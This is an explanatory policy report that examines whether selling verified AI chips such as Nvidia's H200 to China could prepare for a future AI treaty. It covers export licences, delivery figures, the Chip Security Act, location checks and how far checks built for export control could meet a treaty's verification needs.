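# Selling verified AI chips to China as preparation for a future AI treaty

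## What is the argument for selling verified chips before a treaty exists?

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend series. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. The resulting computing power, known as compute, is measured as the number of chips weighted by their performance. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to Chinese customers, and in January 2026 his administration issued rules that cap the volume of those sales (Phillips-Robins and Tan, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, 2026). Some writers on AI governance think that checks on exported chips could also serve as practice for the monitoring that an international agreement on AI would need. If so, selling chips to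 a rival under suitable conditions might help prepare for a treaty that nobody has yet negotiated.

Chips matter here because they are the easiest part of AI development to count. Anyone can copy code or data, but chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make good ones. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares compute to the uranium that nuclear inspectors track, because compute is traceable and quantifiable and its supply chain is highly concentrated. The paper also notes that uranium's enrichment level shows an inspector what it is for, whereas a computation leaves no physical trace on the chip that ran it. Inspectors could therefore count chips much more easily than they could find out what the chips are used for.

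An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer, usually with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. Location verification estimates where a chip is from the time a signal takes to travel to it and back. In remote attestation, a chip sends a message, signed with a secret key, that identifies the chip and the software it is running.

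A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond cannot be more than about 100 kilometres away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for an American bill to require such checks on exported chips, says they are accurate to about 50 miles and can be added with a software update. Attestation is already in commercial use. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres.

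A chip is verified if someone other than its owner is actually checking its location, identity or use. A verification-capable chip has the features those checks require, whether or not anyone uses them. The licence terms for the H200 show how easily the two can be confused. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), exporters must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. But the institute considers it "structurally very difficult" to verify end use inside China, where owners can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real beneficiary. If nobody pings or inspects a chip after it leaves the United States under these terms, it is at best verification-capable.

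### The six premises

No published work appears to make the full case for selling verified chips to prepare for a treaty. The argument below combines points from sources that were mostly written for other purposes.

1. The United States and China may later want a treaty that limits AI development, and neither would rely on one that it could not verify.
2. Verification hardware, and trust in it, take years to put in place, so the work has to begin before the negotiations do.
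3. Chips sold to China now under verification conditions would still be running when a treaty took effect.
4. Operating the checks on those chips would create routines and institutions that a treaty could use.
5. Control of the checks could pass from the seller to the treaty's members jointly.
6. The improvement in the prospects for a treaty is worth more than the compute that China gains.

The demand for verification is the least controversial part of the argument. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote Vice President JD Vance, who told an interviewer he did not know whether the United States would consider pausing frontier development, because China might not pause too. Treaty proposals therefore rely heavily on verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require members to accept continuous on-site verification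 of chip use at declared computing sites, as well as verification mechanisms on the chips, and to power down any chips whose use nobody could verify. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that Plan A, a proposal for a US-Chinese deal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likewise starts from joint control over new chips and shared knowledge of where all existing ones are.

This first premise would fail if the two governments never wanted a limit, or if they wanted to limit something that monitoring data-centre chips would not reveal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that rules on data-centre AI could be verified, but that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Years of experience locating H200s would therefore be of little help with an agreement on drones.

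The evidence on lead time is mixed. The Oxford group thinks that verification of data-centre AI is possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made", and one scheme it describes would require both purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides have verified. It adds that near-term research and state policy can lower later costs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) selects ten mechanisms that could be working in about a year. It cites an estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for firmware development and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the network of servers that measure the delays.

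If a location check can be added in a year through a software update, nobody needs to sell chips in 2026 to have it in 2030. Hardware secure enough for two hostile states to trust with their safety takes longer to develop, and the chips now on sale don't have it. The premise is therefore a better reason to start research early than to start sales early. It supports early sales somewhat more if negotiators would accept a modest standard at first. In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (security processors that would sit beside an AI chip and prove or enforce agreed rules), Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect a future international body to begin with a better-than-nothing interim standard built on existing technology. The premise would weaken again if chips already in use could be retrofitted to meet a treaty's requirements, since any chip could then join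 the system late.

An AI chip's life cycle is "typically only a few years", according to *Article VI*, a draft treaty article with commentary on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book against building superintelligence. Phillips-Robins and Tan say several years, and mention that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the controls tightened in 2023. Even in Plan A's own scenario, there is no political opening for such a deal until 2028 or 2029. A chip sold in 2026 would then be two or three years old, probably still running but well behind the frontier. If negotiations continue into the 2030s, its owner may well have replaced it. Sellers can count on verified chips being in use when a deal is reached only if sales continue, so that each generation of retired chips is replaced by another sold under the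 same conditions.

Avellar and Grunewald directly support the claim that running the checks would teach something useful. They write that export controls offer a chance to test mechanisms that could later support broader AI agreements, and that near-term export checks could also help to monitor such agreements. Under their proposals, BIS would keep a registry of chip serial numbers and owners. It would also accredit private auditors, though no such accreditation system exists yet. It might pick a chip at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to an American embassy or consulate for examination.

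Selling verified chips now would also let inspectors learn how people cheat before a treaty depends on catching them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, repackaged with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that was already gone.

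Aarne and Petrie, the other main source for this premise, suggest that one of the first governance uses of hardware checks may be to verify what buyers say about their chips when a country sells to places it does not trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly connects location reports for export control to international cooperation against the spread of advanced chips to terrorist groups or rogue states.

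But the buyers in Aarne and Petrie's proposal are in third countries, which Washington restricts for fear that chips will leak from there to Chinese users. Avellar and Grunewald would begin their random return requests in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. American officials and their auditors would gain practice in running the checks, but China would gain none, since the system exists to keep chips from reaching it. To apply the premise to sales to China, one has to assume that Chinese buyers would tolerate the same checks and that Chinese officials would take some part in them. If the checks are never carried out, lapse once the chips have arrived, or run without any Chinese participation, a treaty will have little to build on.

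Three proposals for joint control of the chips describe the finished arrangement, but none explains why a government that had been running the checks alone, with its own firm holding the keys, would give up that position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry of chip owners and locations under a central regulator, and a shared list of countries to which a seller could in effect export only with a licence from an international authority. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would require a quorum of authorised parties to approve any change to the rules on the chips. Aarne and Petrie add an international body to oversee production. If a seller refused to share control after some years of sales, that would be the plainest evidence against the premise that such sales prepare for a treaty.

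The last premise compares the benefit of conditional sales with their harm. Suppose the sales raise the probability of a workable treaty by *d*, such a treaty is worth *V*, and *C* is the harm from stronger Chinese AI in the meantime. The sales are worthwhile if *d* × *V* is greater than *C*. Nobody knows *V*, and people who fear extinction from AI will put it very high. But a high *V* supports the sales only if *d* is positive, and *d* could be negative. *Noahpinion's 23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, for instance, recommends a longer American lead partly because it would increase US leverage in negotiations. If a lead in compute is what makes China willing to negotiate, shrinking that lead through chip sales makes a treaty less likely, and a larger *V* makes the resulting loss greater.

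Selling China enough verified chips to make up a large share of its compute would sharply reduce the American lead. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American advantage in total compute at roughly 10 to 1. If the American stock stays fixed, every newly sold chip is verified, and nobody checks the chips China already has, the remaining lead is 10 × (1 − *v*) to 1, where *v* is the verified share of China's compute after the sales. Bringing half of China's compute under verification would therefore cut the lead to 5 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who favour capped sales for commercial reasons, would stop at 8 or 9 to 1, which corresponds to a verified share of between 10 and 20 percent.

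A treaty that limits AI development has to cover the other 80 percent as well. Aarne and Petrie note that verifying selected chips does not reveal what happens in data centres without them, and that fear of secret training elsewhere could keep a race going. At any volume of sales that American policymakers are likely to accept, the chips themselves would be a minor part of the preparation for a treaty, and most of the value would have to come from the practice of checking them.

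### Who has come closest to making the argument

Scott Alexander also sees an overlap between the sales and a treaty, but he opposes the sales. In a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he lists the January conditions, including bank-style identity checks on customers, certification of physical security, and independent laboratory tests of each chip's performance. He judges these rules to be "a substantial fraction of the way" to the ones in Plan A, yet he calls the sales that produced them a "dumb idea" that will obviously backfire. He wrote the post to reassure Americans that chip regulation is ordinary, and one can accept that while wishing the sales had never happened.

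Effective Altruism Forum contributor alesziegler defends easier chip sales as preparation for a joint pause in AI development, arguing that export controls are a hostile act in the domain where the two countries will need to trust each other. This argument includes the first and last premises but no verification conditions, so it supports selling chips of any kind.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would let certain less-trusted intermediate countries buy more chips if the chips carried certified security features, but it does not include China. Avellar and Grunewald make the clearest link between export checks and treaties. However, they wrote their paper to help the United States enforce its controls, and it does not argue for selling anything to China.

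### The dependence argument

Officials in Washington hear a different argument for selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long maintained that sales make Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while bans push Chinese rivals to innovate. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, in The Korea Times, reports that he repeated the warning about bans to Congress in December 2026. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) quotes two US officials who put the argument more bluntly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Huawei's ambitions abroad, "We do not want the standard to become Chinese."

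The dependence argument and the treaty argument both recommend selling chips to China, but they need different things to be true. Dependence works only while China keeps buying and the United States controls the supply, and preparing for a treaty requires the United States to eventually share that control. Verification is central to the treaty argument, but it is mostly a hindrance to winning customers, because a buyer with a choice will prefer a chip that does not report to a foreign government. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists international coordination and the removal of export controls "to keep China dependent on US chips" as separate plans.

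In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejected the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. The Korea Times quotes him as writing that the Chinese cannot be made "addicted" because they are "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He wrote that this will take them many years, and that American sales would only give them "a big boost" in the meantime. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. But the evidence on Beijing's intentions favours Amodei. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, also finds that the hope of keeping China dependent does not fit Beijing's push for self-reliance. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted some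 H200 sales that Washington had licensed.

Amodei's reply weakens the treaty argument less, because that argument can hold even if China makes its own chips. Chinese engineers who had spent some years working with attestation and inspections might build the same features into Huawei's products, where a treaty would need them anyway. The reply still weakens two of the six premises. If China's own production grows regardless, American chips will be a shrinking share of what a treaty has to monitor. And the boost that Amodei describes is the *C* in the comparison above, which the United States bears at the time of sale, whether or not a treaty follows.

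## How many US AI chips does China have, and are any of them verified?

No one has published a reliable count of the American AI chips in China. Analysts would need to know how many arrived before the export controls, how many have been legally imported or smuggled since, and how many of each group still work. The licensed sales of 2026 are easier to track. American officials approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers, and probably tens of thousands had reached the mainland when Nvidia stopped shipping in November. Nothing in the published rule or in reports on the licences suggests that anyone outside China was checking those chips after they arrived.

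### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The October 2022 controls blocked exports to China of chips above a set level of performance. A year later, BIS tightened them to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the new rules added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. The rules kept a presumption of denial for China, so officials would normally refuse a licence.

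Nvidia then designed the H20, a slower chip that it could still sell there. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the older H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20, depending on the number format. Chinese companies still bought the H20 because they preferred Nvidia's software and because the chip outperformed most of what domestic firms could make in volume. The United States later banned the H20 too, then let sales resume in July 2025.

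John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, protested. Among other things, he cited reports that Tencent had trained a large model on H20s, which would have required a cluster big enough to count as a restricted supercomputer under American rules. If he was right, a rule on how chips are used had already failed, and Washington knew only because people had written about Tencent's work.

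According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some former officials worried that the government was trading national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, neither of which involves checking the chips.

Trump announced the H200 approval on 8 December 2025, and the terms again included a payment to the US government. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes an arrangement in which the chips go to the United States for inspection and the government collects a 25 percent duty before they go on to China.

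### What the January 2026 rule checks

The legal basis for these sales is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance (TPP), a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on, must be below 21,000. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 16,000.

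Exports of a product to China and Macau are also capped at 50 percent of what American customers have received since it went on sale. The cap is expressed in units in the preamble and in aggregate TPP in the operative text, but the two are equivalent for a single model. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones.

A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no stake in the deal, must then test the chips there before the exporter can ship them. It may choose a sample from each batch to test, and it must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. This is third-party verification, but it covers only the chips' specifications and ends before they leave the country.

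Checks on how the chips are used in China rely on paperwork. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's customer-screening procedures and physical security, and a list of the remote users the buyer intends to serve in China and six other countries. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

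The clause on weights comes closest to what a treaty on AI development would need to monitor, but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce it. Several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. Read literally, the clause would bar a cloud company from publishing the weights of any model trained on licensed H200s. US officials could see that the company had published the weights, but would have no way to tell which chips it had used to train the model.

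Under the rule, BIS will also "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that this will achieve much. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, he argues that Commerce has few ways to prove that a certification is knowingly false or that a buyer is ignoring it. He adds that the most likely buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, have documented relationships with China's military and security services, so a promise to keep the military from using the chips contradicts what is already public.

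Probably no licence required on-chip verification in China, though a condition in an individual licence file could still prove otherwise. The rule itself does not require it, and mentions no location check, remote attestation or visit to the data centre by an American inspector. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that Commerce may still attach whatever conditions it chooses to a single licence. Nvidia has described its licences as carrying "strict conditions and limited volumes" without saying what the conditions were. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence files in November 2026, neither its announcement nor the Reuters report on it mentioned a verification check.

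### Approved, ordered and delivered

In public debate about the H200, people often conflate four numbers: how many chips Chinese firms ordered, how many exporters asked permission to ship, how many the US government approved and how many arrived.

Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports applications for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000, or about a quarter. The committee also found that Nvidia had asked to route some sales through firms that may be fronts for chip smuggling. Under any verification scheme, such intermediaries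 would be among those reporting where the chips went.

The US approved the sales between December 2025 and May 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which account for 31 percent of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have military backing.

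Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. In May, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 but that none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

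Shipments then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. Meanwhile Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic processors, was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

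These figures are hard to reconcile. Selling 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would mean a price of $4,000 each, a small fraction of what a processor of this class costs. Kessler describes sales before that quarter as trivial, so most of the chips in Hong Kong were probably stock that Nvidia had not yet booked as sold, unless the Reuters figure is too high. For the mainland, "several" companies with 10,000 chips each suggests a total in the tens of thousands.

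On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, as saying that China had largely refused the deliveries before then. Huang returned as chief executive later that month, but the halt was still in place in early December.

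The treaty argument depends on chips being delivered, because nobody can practise verification on approved chips that never ship. Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse allow practice only in counting them. The United States accepted the political downsides of approving almost 900,000 chips but got, at most, a few data centres' worth of hardware on which it could have tried out verification, and it seems not to have done so.

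### The checks that do exist

The most advanced American checks on exported chips apply outside China. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software confirms the location, authenticity and working state of the processors in a data centre. Nvidia says more than 100,000 processors already use it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The requirement covers only "some" overseas providers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and the data are meant for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

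It is unclear whether anyone other than the owners is checking all of these 100,000 chips. The software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Korean paper. This suggests the operator keeps the records until an auditor asks for them. Monitoring its own chips gives a company a good inventory system, but the chips aren't verified until Commerce audits them.

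Smugglers can avoid the software by not running it. Servers with Blackwell chips (the generation after Hopper) reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and on the day of Nvidia's announcement the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025. Fleet Intelligence could have shown an auditor that servers were missing in Malaysia, but it would not have located them in Shanghai.

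Neither account of the new requirement mentions the H200s that Alibaba, Tencent and others already hold.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines the term broadly enough to include location checks by signal timing, periodic audits at the customer's site, and periodic certification by an American company that still controls the chips. The draft also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or location hardware on the chip.

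Two of the draft's lesser-known provisions matter more for a treaty. The first would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current user, and make exporters supply the information. This would resemble the chip registry that several treaty proposals call for, although it would belong to one government. Under the second, Commerce would recommend where export rules could be more flexible for chips that carry approved mechanisms, which would write the principle of conditional sale into law. Neither provision excludes China by name, but the draft's stated concern is diversion to China.

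The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act by voice vote in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) finds two weaknesses in that version: Commerce has a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and the on-site audits need only be "periodic". Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move the evidence first.

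The March text requires mechanisms that show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". That question is clear for a chip in Malaysia but barely makes sense for an H200 that Tencent bought with a licence, because that chip is already in the destination of concern legally. The requirement covers exports to any foreign country, so it seems to include such sales. But Commerce could meet it with a check that the chip is still somewhere in China, which would not show who was using it or what for.

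The Chip Security Act had reached the last stage of the legislative process by early December. The Senate had included it and two other chip measures in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had given lawmakers its comments but had not endorsed the three measures. According to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to put them in the final bill on 3 December. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

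One of its companions, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. American law would then require verification while blocking the sales that might bring China under that requirement.

### How much compute the H200s would add

McGuire estimates that one million H200s, roughly what the January cap allows, would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250 percent compared with relying on domestic chips alone. On that estimate, the H200s would make up 71 percent (2.5/3.5) of the compute installed that year. If all of them were verified, most of China's new compute would be under some kind of check.

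His estimate implies that China's own factories produce the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s a year, but that number is very uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected 800,000. By their figures, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's best chip, so the forecasts equal roughly 150,000 and 600,000 H200s. If China's total domestic output in 2026 falls in that range, one million H200s would make up 62 to 87 percent of the year's new compute.

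The record gives a much lower figure. If 50,000 H200s reached the mainland in 2026, which is consistent with the reports about the internet companies, they would make up 11 percent of the 450,000 chips added that year, using McGuire's figure for domestic production. If Beijing also let in the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, the share would rise to 62 percent. A decision by Chinese customs officials would then affect the size of a verified stock more than anything in the American rule.

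These figures cover only the compute added in one year. The effect on the overall balance also depends on the existing stock, and Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current American lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Phillips-Robins earlier cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that unrestricted exports would send China more than 2 million chips within a year. The lead would then shrink to between 1.2 to 1 and 5 to 1. Because the United States could keep a comfortable advantage or lose almost all of it, such a policy is hard to defend as a modest concession in return for practice in verification.

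Smaller sales would add much less to China's compute. Phillips-Robins expected that, if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the H200s would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. The case for conditional sales is strongest here, because a company that buys a licensed chip instead of a smuggled one adds little to China's compute and replaces a chip that nobody could have inspected with one that somebody could. But this benefit depends on the licensed chip carrying a check, and it does not extend to Blackwell chips, which no Chinese buyer can get legally.

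### How fast a verified share shrinks

Suppose verified chips made up half of all the compute in China, which is as much as an advocate of the sales could hope for, and the sales then stopped. The verified chips would still be there, but their share would shrink as the total stock grew. If the share starts at *v* and the total stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, the share after *n* years is *v*/*g*ⁿ. If the stock doubles every year, the verified share falls from half to a sixteenth, or about 6 percent, after three years.

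| Yearly growth of China's total compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 22% | 15% |
| 2 times | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 3 times | 17% | 6% | 2% |

These growth rates are illustrative. Nobody can say with confidence how fast the national stock is growing, because estimates of one company's output in one year differ by a factor of four. But even in the slowest of the three cases, 85 percent of China's compute is outside the checks after three years.

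The table also leaves out chip retirements. If owners replace verified chips after four years, the verified share then drops to zero, however slowly the rest of the stock has grown. Owners who dislike the checks might replace the chips sooner.

Continued sales could hold the verified share steady, but only if they grew as fast as China's total stock. Suppose China has one million verified H200s in a total stock equivalent to two million, and that stock doubles every year. Keeping the verified share at half would take another one million verified chips in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third, or seven million in all. The January rule would not allow that many. Its cap depends on how many chips of the same model American customers have bought, and it will stop rising as those customers move to newer models. McGuire estimates that the cap allows about one million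 H200s and perhaps another million H100s. According to its summary, the rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026, so later models do not qualify.

A starting share of half was generous, because the volumes that Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept correspond to 10 to 20 percent. Three doublings would reduce that to between 1 and 3 percent, so by 2029 the chips sold in 2026 would be a very small part of what a treaty had to monitor.

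### The compute that no licensed sale covers

Huawei and other domestic makers supply the part of China's compute that is most certain to grow. Phillips-Robins reported in 2025 that Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027, and that American firms would make at least fifty times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2026, adjusted for performance. American chips could therefore dominate China's stock for some years if both governments allowed it, but Beijing does not want that. Conditions on American licences cannot cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

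Smuggled American chips come with no conditions attached. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the method is sound, inspectors could learn something about the hardware used to train a model without access to the chips, but only when the developer publishes the weights.

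The US government's position on such chips has been unclear. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the Commerce Department had said in its May guidance that Chinese companies could keep Blackwells they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves.

Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. After BIS barred exports to Chinese-owned firms in third countries in 2023, chip imports surged in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared free to rent time on them in data centres in nearby countries. A count of the chips inside China would miss this rented compute, even though the models trained on it belong to Chinese developers.

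On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to close this route. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. That is the computing power of about 750 H200s, by a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across several buildings. It also covers chips already installed if the operator later rents them to Chinese firms. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licences for most advanced chips.

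The rule may not last in its current form. BIS had advised that the export regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises both points. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule and supports legislation to give it a firmer legal basis.

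If the rule holds, data centres outside China will have to identify and record who owns their customers. This will give Commerce its first broad view of who uses American chips after export. Many of these data centres are neoclouds that may also have to run Fleet Intelligence. But the records are meant to keep Chinese developers from using the chips. A developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia will turn to Huawei's processors or smuggled chips, and American officials will know less about its computing than they did while it was renting.

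## Can a check built for export control serve a treaty?

Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 H200s, and a daily check always finds every chip at its licensed location. That would satisfy an American export official. But the company could finish a training run of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the limit in one detailed treaty draft, in about 28 hours. The location check would give the same result before, during and after the run.

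Checks built for export control would therefore meet only some of a treaty's verification needs. They can help inspectors establish which chips exist and where they are, but they show very little about what the chips compute, and they cover only chips subject to American rules.

### What export officials and treaty inspectors need to know

Avellar and Grunewald sort near-term export checks into three classes: location checks establish whether a chip is still where its licence allows, user checks who is buying or renting it, and use checks whether it serves a forbidden purpose. Six of their ten mechanisms check location, which makes sense when the usual offence is smuggling. Only two check use. One compares a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, and they rate its effectiveness as low. The other audits how much compute a cloud company has supplied to each customer, and they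 rate its effectiveness as medium.

Under a treaty that limits AI development, how chips are used matters most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper with full draft treaty articles, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which are about as fast as H200s at arithmetic, would have to be in a declared facility.

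A hidden cluster below the size limit could hardly complete a banned run, because 16 H100s working at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so 1,000 chips would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 would need 28 hours.

A looser treaty would be easier to check. The draft's limit is strict compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise that threshold to 10²⁶. A company with 10,000 H200s would need 117 days to reach a treaty limit of 10²⁶, which would give inspectors far longer to notice the training run. But developers could also legally train much more capable models.

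A treaty check would also face a different likely cheat. Avellar and Grunewald rate their mechanisms against state-linked buyers, firms that hide behind shell companies, and brokers whose business is diverting chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a well-resourced government, which may control the chips, the building that houses them, and its staff.

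Each country would also be suspicious of the other. China would want evidence about American data centres, since the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China. American export checks provide none, because they apply only to chips that leave the country.

### How a location check works

The check starts when a server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server then verifies the signature, which shows which chip replied and that it signed the number after the server sent it.

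The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through fibre at 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A round trip of 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres. Supporters of the Chip Security Act claim an accuracy of 50 miles, which corresponds to a round trip of about 0.8 milliseconds. Detours in the cable and the time the chip spends on signing lengthen the round trip, so the chip is normally closer than the limit.

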